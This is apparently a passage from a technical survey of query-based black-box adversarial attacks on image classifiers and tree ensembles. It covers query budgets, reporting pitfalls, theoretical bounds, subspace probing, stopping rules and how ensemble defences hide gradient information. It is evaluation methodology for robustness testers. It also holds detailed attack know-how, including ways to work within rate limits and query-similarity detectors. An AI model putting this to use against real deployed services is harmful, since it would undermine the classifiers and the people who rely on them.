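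The whole test takes Q times the number of pictures in queries. At 24,900 queries each, 1,000 pictures take 24.9 million queries. If the defence runs five networks on every input, that means about 125 million forward passes.

### How published budgets fell

*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) traces how many queries hard-label attacks used on one ImageNet picture. The Boundary Attack needed about a million. HopSkipJump and QEBA brought this down to tens of thousands, and GeoDA, which also estimates the boundary's normal, to a few thousand. No hard-label paper had yet reported results for fewer than 1,000 queries.

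Much of the method behind hard-label attacks is older than the literature on adversarial examples. Starting in 1997, researchers trying to remove hidden watermarks from images used bisection, gradient estimates at the decision boundary, and searches in fewer dimensions. According to Maho and colleagues, HopSkipJump closely resembles one of those watermark attacks.

They also noticed that the distance stops improving while an attack estimates a gradient, so their own attack, SurFree, estimates none. It starts from a boundary point at distance d from the original picture and picks a random direction perpendicular to the line between them. It then tests points in the plane defined by the line and that direction, each at an angle θ from the line and a distance d cos θ from the original. If the boundary is flat and its normal within this plane makes an angle ψ with the line, the nearest boundary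 point in the plane is at θ = ψ. Bisection over the angle finds this point because the tested points are misclassified between 0 and ψ and correctly classified beyond ψ.

SurFree tries up to three angles on each side of the line. If all six points have the correct label, it picks another direction. Otherwise it bisects in at most ten steps, so no direction takes more than 16 queries.

On 350 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-18, the attacks got within an L2 distance of 10 for these shares of pictures:

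| Queries | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13% | 25% | 32% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 52% | 46% | 57% |
| 2,000 | 40% | 70% | 69% | 73% |

A distance of 10 is generous because it allows a typical change of 6 or 7 brightness steps in every colour value. Within a distance of 5, SurFree succeeded on only 31% of pictures after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack used a million queries because it ran until it converged, so part of the fall in budgets comes from accepting larger changes. With 10,000 queries, QEBA overtook SurFree, reaching an average distance of 2.09 compared with SurFree's 2.72.

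By 2026, query budgets for undefended networks had fallen much further. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that DPAttack needed a median of only 39 queries on an undefended ResNet-50, with an L-infinity bound of 0.05. That median doesn't indicate how many queries a defended model requires. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, give 10,000 queries as the usual budget for a black-box attack, and Chen and Gu allowed 40,000 when they tested defended networks.

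### Averages that leave out the failures

Papers often report the average number of queries over successful attacks only. An attack that breaks only the easiest pictures then looks cheap. The results on the ResNet-50, with a limit of 5,000 queries, show how badly this can mislead:

| Attack | Success | Average over successes | Average with each failure counted as 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 21.0% | 210 | 3,994 |
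| TtBA | 67.5% | 1,441 | 2,598 |
| RayS | 100.0% | 522 | 522 |
| DPAttack | 100.0% | 180 | 180 |

The usual average counts only successful attacks. By that measure, HopSkipJump needs about one-seventh as many queries as TtBA, a newer attack that also estimates the boundary's normal, although TtBA broke more than three times as many pictures. If each failure is counted as 5,000 queries, TtBA has the lower average. Even that figure is too low for the failures, because they would have needed more queries and nobody knows how many. Medians over successes also ignore failures. Reporting success rates at several fixed budgets avoids these problems.

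The 21% for HopSkipJump may also be too low. Chen and colleagues measured a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries, so their attack succeeded on more than half of the images within 0.05. Their small sample, 100 images from ten classes, may explain part of the gap, but different settings or a different version of the attack probably contributed too. It is worth checking who ran each attack before taking a query budget from a comparison.

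### What theory says about the minimum

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) ask how many queries an attacker needs to cause at least half of the errors that someone with full knowledge of the classifier could cause. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the training method, but not the training examples or any random choices made in training. After the queries, the attacker must commit to a rule for changing every possible input.

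The bound comes from counting. With q yes-or-no answers, an attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose that no single rule succeeds on more than a share s of the classifiers that training could have produced. All the rules together then succeed on at most a share 2^q s. If the attacker may fail with probability κ at most, it follows that

$$q \ge \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{s}$$

If s is one in a million and κ is 1%, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. For the bound to reach 1,000 queries, s would have to be about 1 in 2^1000. The bound is therefore large only when training can produce an enormous variety of decision boundaries. Głuch and Urbanke describe such boundaries as having high entropy.

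A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. When the data lie along two parallel lines, the number of queries an attack needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples, because the boundary in one place reveals little about the boundary elsewhere. For a simple network with quadratic units that separates two concentric spheres, the number of queries grows at least in proportion to the dimension.

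These results have little bearing on an ordinary robustness test. The theorem covers two-class tasks with separable classes, and Głuch and Urbanke consider only L2 changes. The theorem bounds the number of queries needed to learn to attack the whole distribution, whereas SPSA and RayS start over on each image. It also offers no protection against the model's owner, because an attacker who knows the training examples and can repeat the training exactly needs no queries.

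Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly consider a narrower problem, recovering the sign of every gradient entry. They imagine an oracle that knows all D signs. The attacker proposes a list of signs, and the oracle returns the number that are wrong, known as the Hamming distance. An earlier theorem that they cite shows that finding every sign takes at least D/log₂(D + 1) queries, and they prove that D queries are enough. The lower bound is again a matter of counting, since each reply is one of D + 1 numbers and so carries at most log₂(D + 1) bits. This gives:

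| | Coordinates | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 266 | 3,072 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 8,752 | 150,528 |

The theorem assumes that each reply gives the exact number of correct signs. A classifier's scores provide this number only if the loss is locally linear, all gradient entries have the same size and the attacker knows that size, because the slope along a list of signs then depends only on how many are correct. With only labels, a query reveals at most one bit, whether the classifier was right or wrong, so the same counting argument gives a minimum of D queries instead of D/log₂(D + 1).

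Neither minimum applies to fooling a classifier, because an attack can succeed even when many of its signs are wrong. SignHunter, a score-based attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, flips smaller and smaller blocks of signs, as RayS does, but keeps the flips that raise the loss. Its full search on a 784-pixel handwritten digit takes 2,047 flips, but it needed 12 queries on average to fool a standard digit classifier.

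### Probing in fewer dimensions

The largest practical saving comes from searching only some of the possible directions. If the attacker draws probes from a subspace with k dimensions instead of all D, the same number of probes covers the subspace much more thoroughly. Li and colleagues tried three subspaces for ImageNet pictures, each with 9,408 dimensions, one sixteenth of the total:

- **Coarse resolution.** The attacker draws noise on a 56 by 56 grid and enlarges it smoothly to 224 by 224.
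- **Low frequencies.** The attacker combines only slowly varying wave patterns, using the transform behind JPEG compression.
- **Principal components.** The attacker computes 280,000 gradients on five other networks and keeps the 9,408 directions that account for most of their variation.

The benefit depends on ρ, the length of the gradient's projection onto the subspace divided by the gradient's full length. Restricting the probes to the subspace multiplies the cosine by about ρ√(D/k), so it helps only if ρ exceeds √(k/D), which is 0.25 here. A random subspace has a ρ of about 0.25, so it gives no benefit. Li and colleagues measured a ρ of 0.5, which doubles the cosine. With 100 probes, their formula gives an increase from 0.02 to 0.04, although they report 0.06. Because the cosine grows with the square root of the number of probes, doubling it should mean that about a quarter as many probes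 are needed to reach the same cosine.

The measured saving was smaller. In a targeted attack on 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures, HopSkipJump got within an L2 distance of about 3.9 for 28% of pairs after 20,000 queries. After 10,000 queries, the coarse-resolution version reached 32%, the low-frequency version 30%, and the principal-component version 20%. Li and colleagues suspect that the principal-component version did worse because 280,000 gradients were too few to find the best components.

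An attack restricted to a subspace cannot reach every direction. However many probes it makes, the cosine between its estimate and the gradient cannot exceed ρ. If the boundary is flat and the whole change to the picture must stay in the subspace, the nearest boundary point the attack can reach is 1/ρ times as far away as the true nearest one. Suppose the boundary is 0.3 from a picture, the L2 bound is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5. The attack then finds no boundary point closer than 0.6, which is outside the bound, so the tester counts a vulnerable picture as robust.

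Maho and colleagues show how much the choice of subspace matters. They ran SurFree on ImageNet for 1,000 queries and measured these average L2 distances:

| Directions | Average distance |
|---|---|
| All pixels | 17.20 |
| Wave patterns across the whole picture, 50% kept | 15.35 |
| Wave patterns across the whole picture, 25% kept | 21.23 |
| Wave patterns within 8 by 8 squares, 50% kept | 10.69 |
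| Wave patterns within 8 by 8 squares, 25% kept | 9.93 |

Restricting the search to a quarter of the patterns within small squares gave the best result in the table, but restricting it to a quarter of the whole-picture patterns gave a worse result than an unrestricted search.

One remedy is to start coarse and add detail later. RayS and SignHunter do this by shrinking their blocks, so the restriction disappears if the budget lasts long enough. In *Less is More*, Garcia, Chen and colleagues propose an attack that starts at a low resolution and raises it as progress slows.

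Garcia and colleagues offer another explanation for why fewer dimensions help. Natural pictures occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and this part is often called the data manifold. They found that attacks with fewer dimensions produce adversarial examples closer to the manifold, by up to a factor of ten on their measures. They regard such examples as ordinary generalisation errors, which the classifier could also make on natural pictures.

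They treat the attack as a chain in which the true gradient depends on the manifold and the attacker's estimate depends on the true gradient. By a standard result in information theory, the estimate cannot contain more information about the manifold than the gradient does. In a simple model with normally distributed data, they calculate that the gradient contains more of this information per coordinate when there are fewer coordinates.

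This only weakly supports the explanation. The calculation raises the upper bound on what the attacker could learn, but doesn't show that the attacker learns more. The chain is an assumption, and nobody can measure the distance to the true manifold, so the experiments use two measures of visual similarity instead. Coarse perturbations are smooth by construction and would probably score well on those measures whatever the attacker had learned. A simpler explanation for why the attack needs fewer queries is that a larger share of the gradient lies inside the subspace.

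### When to stop

A tester can judge a query budget by plotting robust accuracy against the number of queries. One long run is enough if the attack's settings do not depend on the budget, because recording the query at which the attack first succeeds on each image gives the accuracy at every smaller budget. If the curve is still falling at the end, the budget was too small.

A flat curve is less conclusive. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* includes a test on a large CLIP model, which labels pictures by matching them to text. With an L-infinity bound of 0.05 and 200 pictures per limit, the attacks succeeded on these shares:

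| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 23.5% | 38.0% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 | 25.0% | 51.0% | 78.5% |
| 3,000 | 26.5% | 73.0% | 88.5% |
| 6,000 | 27.0% | 82.0% | 92.5% |
| 15,000 | 33.0% | 91.5% | 98.0% |
| 40,000 | 40.0% | 95.5% | 100.0% |

HopSkipJump gained only 3.5 points between 500 and 6,000 queries, then another 13 by 40,000. A tester who saw only its first four results would have thought that the attack had levelled off and that 73% of the pictures were robust, although DPAttack eventually broke them all.

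Progress on the surviving pictures is a better sign that the query budget may be too small. For a hard-label attack, the tester can track the distance from each surviving picture to the nearest misclassified picture found so far, and for SPSA, the picture's margin. On the ImageNet ResNet, HopSkipJump's median L-infinity distance fell from 0.017 after 5,000 queries to 0.007 after 20,000. Under a bound of 1/255, or about 0.004, more than half of the pictures would have survived at both budgets, even though the distance was still falling rapidly.

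A workable stopping rule is therefore:

1. Run the attack with a budget Q and calculate robust accuracy at Q/4, Q/2 and Q.
2. Double Q if either doubling lowered accuracy by a percentage point or more.
3. Double Q as well if the median distance or margin of the surviving pictures improved by more than about 5% in the last doubling.
4. Otherwise stop, and report the whole curve with the final accuracy.

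The thresholds of one point and 5% are a matter of judgement, and one point means little on fewer than a few hundred pictures. When both curves are flat, more queries with the same attack and settings are unlikely to help, but a different attack may still succeed.

### Services that limit or compare queries

A commercial service may not allow the budget that this rule requires. Chen and colleagues report that Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, an attack that uses 25,000 queries per picture takes about 14 minutes for one picture and nearly ten days for 1,000. Some defences also store recent queries, or compact summaries of them, and look for series of similar pictures. Ali and colleagues describe detectors that compare each query with earlier ones, group similar queries or examine how successive queries differ. When a detector finds a match, the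 service may reject the query or repeat an earlier answer. Either response can stop an attack without making the classifier more robust. A tester who wants to measure the classifier should therefore ask the owner to switch the detector off, and test the complete service separately.

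## Why a random direction is harmless and when probing still works

SPSA and HopSkipJump draw their directions at random, even though random noise almost never changes a picture's label. This works because they use each direction as a probe, which only has to change the classifier's output by an amount the attacker can measure, and not as a perturbation that has to carry the picture across the decision boundary.

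### One direction, two uses

Suppose the boundary is flat, with unit normal n, and lies at an L2 distance r from the picture. A step of length t along a random unit direction u brings the picture t(n·u) closer to the boundary. Half of all directions lead away from it. The squares of u's D components sum to 1, so the component along n typically has a size of about 1/√D. A direction that leads toward the boundary therefore typically reaches it after a distance of about r√D, which is 55r on CIFAR-10. To cross within 10r, a direction needs a component of at least 0.1 along n, about 5.5 times the typical size. This component is nearly normally distributed for large D, so the chance is about 1.5 in 100 million.

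For example, suppose the correct class leads by 2 logits and r is 0.2, so the lead shrinks by 10 logits per unit of distance straight towards the boundary. A typical random direction reaches the boundary only at a length of about 11. By then a typical colour value has changed by 0.2, or 51 of its 255 brightness steps, and the noise is plainly visible. A step of 0.1 along the same direction changes the lead by only about 0.018 logits. This is too small to change the classification, but the attacker can measure it if the classifier returns exact scores. A direction that leads away from the boundary is just as informative, because the attacker can reverse it.

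The attacker gains much more by combining probes. An estimate from 100 random directions has a cosine of 0.18 with the gradient, so the attacker can cross the boundary by moving the picture along the estimate by about 5.6r, where r is the distance to the boundary along the gradient. A step of the same length in any one of the 100 directions would have had less than one chance in 10²² of crossing.

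When an attacker sees only labels, a probe has to cross the decision boundary to reveal anything, so HopSkipJump probes from a point where r is almost zero.

The same factor appears under an L-infinity bound. Randomly moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image up or down by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 1.74, but typically moves the image only 0.03 towards or away from a flat boundary. If all the gradient entries have the same size, choosing the right signs moves the image the full 1.74 towards the boundary.

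### The shortest perturbation in a random subspace

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied a case between random noise and a full attack. They drew a random subspace with m dimensions and looked for the shortest perturbation inside it that changed the label. For a flat boundary, its length is about

$$r\sqrt{\frac{D}{m}}$$

The projection of the normal onto the subspace has a length of about √(m/D), and the best perturbation in the subspace follows that projection. On CIFAR-10, this gives:

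| Dimensions searched | Shortest perturbation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55r |
| 31 | 10r |
| 307 | 3.2r |
| 768 | 2r |
| 3,072 | r |

Searching 1% of the dimensions cuts the perturbation length from 55r to 10r. The formula also applies to gradient estimates. An estimate made from 100 random directions lies in the subspace they span, so the shortest perturbation it can give is typically about 5.5r. Plain averaging achieves 5.6r, which is why solving for the gradient by least squares gained so little.

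The formula extends to curved boundaries if they are flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary from either side without crossing it. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, their theorem requires a radius of at least 500r, and somewhat more when m is small. The condition applies to the boundary between each pair of classes, because corners where several classes meet can be sharp even for a linear classifier.

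They could not reliably measure this curvature in thousands of dimensions, so they tested the formula directly on four undefended networks, using 1,000 images for each. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the average perturbation was 1.01 times the predicted length when they searched a quarter of the dimensions, and 1.10 times when they searched 1%. On the ImageNet network VGG-19, the ratio at 1% was 1.04. These measurements support the formula better than the curvature condition does, but they stop at 1% of the dimensions, so the factor of 55 for a single direction in a real network is an extrapolation.

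Plots of the decision boundary can mislead for the same reason. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, plots several two-dimensional slices of one network's input space around the same image. The boundary is far from the image in a slice along two random directions, but close and sometimes strongly curved in other slices. Even a subspace built from adversarial directions contains harmless ones. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) sampled random directions inside such subspaces, and some met the boundary only outside the valid pixel range.

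Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that r is so small because each class occupies a region that extends in almost every direction and so comes close to every picture. They started from random noise and changed it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of one class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions had higher robust accuracy.

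Their simplified model, which replaces the region with a random ellipsoid, only partly supports the proposal. Raising the ellipsoid's dimension reduces the expected squared distance to it from about 500 to 50, but that is still a distance of about 7, or 14 times the usual L2 bound of 0.5. The proposal is at least compatible with random noise being harmless, since a region can extend in nearly every direction and still fill very little of the space.

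### Two thousand random perturbations per picture

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared random and adversarial perturbations of the same images. They trained a small network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs. For each correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss once and moved along it until the label changed or the L2 distance reached 5. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations with lengths up to 1, 2, 5 and 10 times that of the successful adversarial one. They also ran the test at ten times the length on two pretrained ImageNet networks.

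The noise columns below show the share of attackable pictures that at least one of the 2,000 perturbations fooled. For the first three collections, the figures are medians over neighbouring pairs of classes, on test pictures:

| Pictures | Fooled by the gradient attack | Noise, 2 times as long | Noise, 5 times | Noise, 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
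| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | | | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | | | 1.4% |

A single perturbation is much less likely to change the label than one would infer from these figures. For one picture of a cat, 83 of the 2,000 longest perturbations changed the label, and for one of an aeroplane, only 4 did.

Still, noise worked far more often than it would if the boundary were flat. With 2,000 perturbations per picture, each ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, about 3 pictures in 100,000 should be misclassified at least once, but Sutton and colleagues measured 40.6% on CIFAR-10. This is probably partly because their attack followed a single gradient direction, so the length it found was only an upper bound on the true distance, r. If r were half that length, the noise would be 20r long. Each perturbation would then have about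 a 0.3% chance of success, and nearly every picture would be misclassified at least once. Curved boundaries may also have contributed, as may the fact that the noise often pushed colour values outside their valid range.

Sutton and colleagues also prove a bound for the flat case. If an attacker draws noise evenly from a ball of radius s around the picture, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

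$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{s^2}\right)^{D/2}$$

On CIFAR-10 this is about 1 in 10 million for s = 10r, and it falls exponentially as D grows if s/r stays the same. The argument fails when typical pictures lie very close to the boundary. Noise of length s moves a picture about s/√D along the normal, so if r also shrinks in proportion to 1/√D, a constant fraction of noise samples cross the boundary as D grows. Sutton and colleagues construct an example in which two classes touch along a flat face. A classifier whose inputs lie this close to the boundary would fail on ordinary noisy pictures, and testers would notice. A somewhat larger distance makes noise harmless but still leaves adversarial examples close to the inputs.

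Training on noisy pictures did not help much. With noise of up to 0.1 per colour value during training, the gradient attack still fooled the classifier on 90.1% of test pictures in the bird-or-cat task, compared with 90.0% without noise. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 85.2% to 82.5%.

### Random patterns that do fool networks

All these results concern directions drawn uniformly at random. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), designed for score access, draws its random changes from a much narrower set. Its L-infinity version starts by adding random vertical stripes as strong as the bound allows, then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts each colour channel inside it to one edge of the bound, and keeps the change only if the margin falls. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds, and the attack never estimates a gradient.

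On an undefended VGG-16 network with a bound of 0.05, the median number of queries was 1, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the pictures. Convolutional networks are especially sensitive to such patterns. On a ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 73 queries, which rose to 401 when Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the squares with scattered pixels and gave every value its own random sign. Random search can therefore work well if the attacker knows which patterns to draw from, instead of drawing uniform noise.

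### Conditions for useful probing

A probing attack needs four things, and each failure has its own symptom:

| Condition | Symptom when it fails |
|---|---|
| The answer changes between probes | Most differences are exactly zero |
| The change is larger than the noise | Repeating one query changes the answer as much as switching to the opposite probe |
| The local slope leads to an adversarial example inside the bound | The margin falls and then stalls, with different results from different starting points |
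| There are enough probes for D | Two independent batches of probes give almost unrelated estimates |

When a probe doesn't change the output, the natural remedy is a longer probe, which may reach past the flat region. Flat regions also arise when a defence takes a vote or a median over several networks.

More probes average out noise that is independent from query to query, although the number required may be very large. Some defences add randomness to increase that number, as in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026).

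**Misleading slopes.** Andriushchenko and colleagues give a clear example. They took a handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity changes, and attacked it under L2 bounds. The black-box attacks had 10,000 queries per picture. Bandits is the version of NES that Ilyas and colleagues had improved with prior knowledge. The network kept the following accuracy:

| Attack | Bound 2.0 | Bound 2.5 |
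|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 79.6% | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% |

PGD had exact gradients, so neither noise nor too few probes can explain its failure. Its result depended heavily on the starting point, and even with 100 starts it fooled the network on far fewer pictures than Square Attack. A better gradient estimate would not have helped Bandits much at the smaller bound, since following the exact gradient did little better.

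An attack is more likely to use too few probes when the image is large. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) uses random directions to attack programs that read text from document images. On a grey scan with a million pixels, 100 directions give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only 0.01.

A tester can check this condition without knowing the true gradient, by making two estimates at the same point from separate batches of n directions. If the scores are exact and the loss is locally linear, the expected cosine between the two estimates is about

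$$\frac{n}{n+D-1}$$

On CIFAR-10, the square of each estimate's cosine with the gradient is 0.25 for batches of 1,000 directions but only 0.03 for batches of 100. Two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, so with small batches the tester has to average the result over many pictures.

### Tree classifiers and the zero difference

Probing a classifier built from decision trees can give badly misleading results, because its output may not change. A decision tree compares the input with a series of thresholds and returns the value stored at the leaf it reaches. XGBoost, a widely used program, adds up the outputs of many trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The score changes only when the input crosses a threshold, so it is constant over small regions and jumps between them.

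Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested XGBoost and random forests on four collections of security data. One describes web addresses that may be phishing attempts, and the other three describe network traffic. Rajhans and Khawarev rescaled each numerical feature to a standard deviation of 1 and allowed every feature to change by up to ε, without requiring the result to describe a possible address or connection. They summarised each test with a robustness index:

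$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon_{\max} = 0.3$$

Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack with bound ε, so the index is the average accuracy as the bound grows from 0 to 0.3. If an attack has no effect, the index equals the accuracy on unaltered inputs. The results were:

| Data (features) | XGBoost, ZOO | XGBoost, Square Attack | Forest, ZOO | Forest, Square Attack |
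|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48) | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.915 | 0.793 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43) | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.184 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10) | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.679 | 0.482 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83) | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.654 | 0.492 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy without any attack was 0.981, so ZOO had almost no effect. ZOO's short probes rarely crossed a threshold, which left nearly all the differences at zero and the direction of each step almost random. Square Attack did far more damage with 150 queries per input than ZOO with 980. It makes changes as large as the bound allows, so it crosses many more thresholds, and it only has to check whether a change helped. Across five random seeds, the average gap between the two indices for XGBoost was between 0.53 and 0.58 on every data set.

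HopSkipJump, which does not need score differences, also did better than ZOO against XGBoost, with an index of 0.653 on the phishing data. Cheng and colleagues had avoided the same flat regions in boosted trees by measuring the boundary radius.

ZOO had more success against random forests, which average the outputs of separately trained trees. A forest's score is still a step function, but Rajhans and Khawarev argue that averaging makes it smoother. Their forests also used deeper trees, with up to 12 levels on the first two data sets compared with 6 for XGBoost. Deeper trees can have many more thresholds for a probe to cross, so ZOO's greater success could come from depth, averaging or both. Rajhans and Khawarev also suggest that ZOO works better with fewer features, but its best result against the forests was on the data set with the most features.

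Giving ZOO more queries did not help against XGBoost on the phishing data. The index stayed at 0.970 whether ZOO measured 12% or all of the features. In a separate test with 50 inputs, it stayed at 0.920 whether ZOO took 20 steps or 200. For the forest, the index fell slightly in both tests. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that the failure is inherent in XGBoost's stepped surface, but neither test varied the length of the probes. Longer probes let Uesato and colleagues get past the rounding steps of JPEG compression, and they might work here too.

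A failed attack can also rank models in the wrong order. ZOO made XGBoost look more robust than the forest on all four data sets, while Square Attack gave the opposite order on three of them. When Rajhans and Khawarev retrained XGBoost on phishing examples altered by Square Attack, its index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755. Under ZOO, the retrained model looked less robust, with its index falling from 0.977 to 0.928, probably because retraining had smoothed its surface and made ZOO's probes more informative.

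The owner of a tree model can use the thresholds directly, without probing. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, describe an input by the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. Their attack starts from a misclassified input and repeatedly moves to a list that differs in one leaf, still gives the wrong label and lies closer to the original input. It found smaller adversarial changes than hard-label attacks on forests and boosted models with up to hundreds of trees.

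## How redundant defences hide the useful direction

Like a decision tree, a defence that combines several neural networks can have flat scores, even if each network alone would give an attacker a smooth and informative score. How much of that information reaches the attacker depends on the rule for combining the networks.

### Four ways to combine members

The simplest rule averages the members' scores. The slope of an average is the average of the slopes, so SPSA can probe the combination like a single network. Averaging also gives little protection, because one very confident member can outweigh the others. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, added the logits of three CIFAR-10 networks, trained with ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART respectively. The sum was 51.9% accurate under attack, compared with 54.9%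 for the MART network alone. On the attacked images, the TRADES and MART networks were still right about two thirds of the time. The network with ordinary adversarial training was right only 48.8% of the time, and its logits had pulled the sum towards the wrong class.

In a majority vote, each member predicts one class and the ensemble outputs the most common prediction. The members' confidence does not affect the vote, so an attacker can bring every member close to an error without changing the output.

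A median rule takes the middle of the members' scores for each class, or sometimes the k-th highest, so an extreme score from one member has little effect. With two classes and an odd number of members, the median margin changes sign exactly when the majority vote changes, so a label-only attack cannot distinguish a median from a vote. SPSA can, because the median still has a slope, although that slope comes from only one member at a time.

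Unanimity with rejection is the strictest of the four rules. The defence returns a label only if all members agree on it and otherwise flags the image as suspicious, so an attacker has to make every member predict the same wrong class.

Suppose that along some direction five members fail at radii of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.20, all with the same wrong label. A majority vote fails at 0.05, when the third member does, and a unanimous defence fails only at 0.20. If a new direction reduces the radius of 0.09 to 0.06 and leaves the others unchanged, neither defence's radius changes. RayS would therefore discard the new direction, although it cuts one member's radius by a third.

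With two classes and an odd number of members, the three attacks observe the following:

| Rule | SPSA | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of scores | The average slope of all members | A normal that combines all members | A radius that depends on every member |
| Majority vote | Zero, unless a probe changes a vote and the defence reports vote shares | The normal of the member with the deciding vote | The middle of the members' radii |
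| Median score | The slope of the middle member | The normal of the middle member | The middle of the members' radii |
| Unanimity with rejection | Zero almost everywhere | The normal of the last member to fail | The largest of the members' radii |

The following three calculations are idealised. They assume flat boundaries and members that fail for unrelated reasons, which real networks rarely do.

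### Five voters and a random direction

Suppose a random perturbation of some fixed length fools each of five members with probability 0.01, independently and always into the same wrong class. The majority is wrong if at least three members fail, which has probability

$$10(0.01)^3(0.99)^2 + 5(0.01)^4(0.99) + (0.01)^5 \approx 0.00001$$

A random perturbation therefore fools the vote about once in 100,000 tries, compared with once in 100 for a single network. At least one member fails in 4.9% of tries, or about one in 20, and an attacker who could read the individual votes would see each of these failures. If the attacker sees only the winning label, it takes about 5,000 times as many tries to see a change.

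With flat boundaries in many dimensions, noise 1.9 times as long would bring the chance of a wrong majority back to 1%, so the vote is not a thousand times as robust. The chance falls so steeply because a 1% event is already in the tail of the distribution, and a wrong majority requires three such events at once.

### Ten members and a shared corner

At the flat boundary of a single network, half of HopSkipJump's probes stay on the misclassified side. Now suppose that m members must all fail, that their boundaries are perpendicular, and that the attack has reached the corner where all the boundaries meet. A probe stays misclassified only if it moves to the wrong side of every boundary, so the share that does is

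$$2^{-m}$$

For ten members, this is one probe in 1,024. The chance that a hundred probes all miss is (1023/1024)^100, or about 91%. When they all miss, every label is the same and HopSkipJump gets no gradient estimate.

In most of the remaining 9% of cases, exactly one probe stays misclassified, and the estimate points almost entirely along that probe. The best direction leads away from all ten boundaries equally. On CIFAR-10, the estimate's cosine with that direction is typically about 0.05, compared with 0.14 at the boundary of a single network.

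HopSkipJump rarely lands exactly on such a corner. At a distance of 1 from the original CIFAR-10 image, its recommended probes typically move only 0.000006 along any one normal. Unless all ten boundaries are about that close, the probes cross only one of them, and the attack measures one member's normal accurately. If a tester lengthens the probes so that rounding doesn't erase them, they will start crossing several boundaries much farther from the corner.

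Knowing one member's normal accurately may still not help. Suppose the original is at (0, 0), and two members fail once the first and second coordinates, respectively, exceed 1. The nearest point that fools both is (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. An attack at (1, 1.2) is 1.56 away and can estimate only the first member's normal. In its fourth round, HopSkipJump steps 0.78 along that normal to (1.78, 1.2), then bisects towards the original until it reaches (1.48, 1), on the second member's boundary. This point is 1.79 away, farther than where the round began. By the 49th round the step is only 0.22, and the same move from (1, 1.2) ends 1.43 from the original, so the second member delays the attack here but does not stop it.

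### Two members that can stall RayS

RayS estimates no normal, so it avoids the problem of the corner, but it can stop at a direction that no single flip improves. Take two linear members with three input coordinates. The correct class leads by 2 in both, and raising the coordinates reduces the lead at rates of (−1, 0, 3) in the first member and (0, −1, 3) in the second. The attack has to fool both. The radii are:

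| Direction | First member fails at | Second member fails at | Both have failed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−, +, +) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (+, −, +) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (+, +, −) | Never | Never | Never |
| (−, −, +) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Starting from the signs (+, +, +), where the radius is 1, no single flip shortens the radius, but flipping the first two signs together halves it. Either of those two flips alone helps against only one member of the defence, and the other member still prevents a shorter radius.

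Two of the single flips leave the radius exactly unchanged, so a small bisection error could lead RayS to accept one and escape. Replacing the zeros in the weights with 0.1 removes these ties. The starting radius is then 0.95. Flipping either of the first two signs lengthens it to 1.05, but flipping both shortens it to 0.51.

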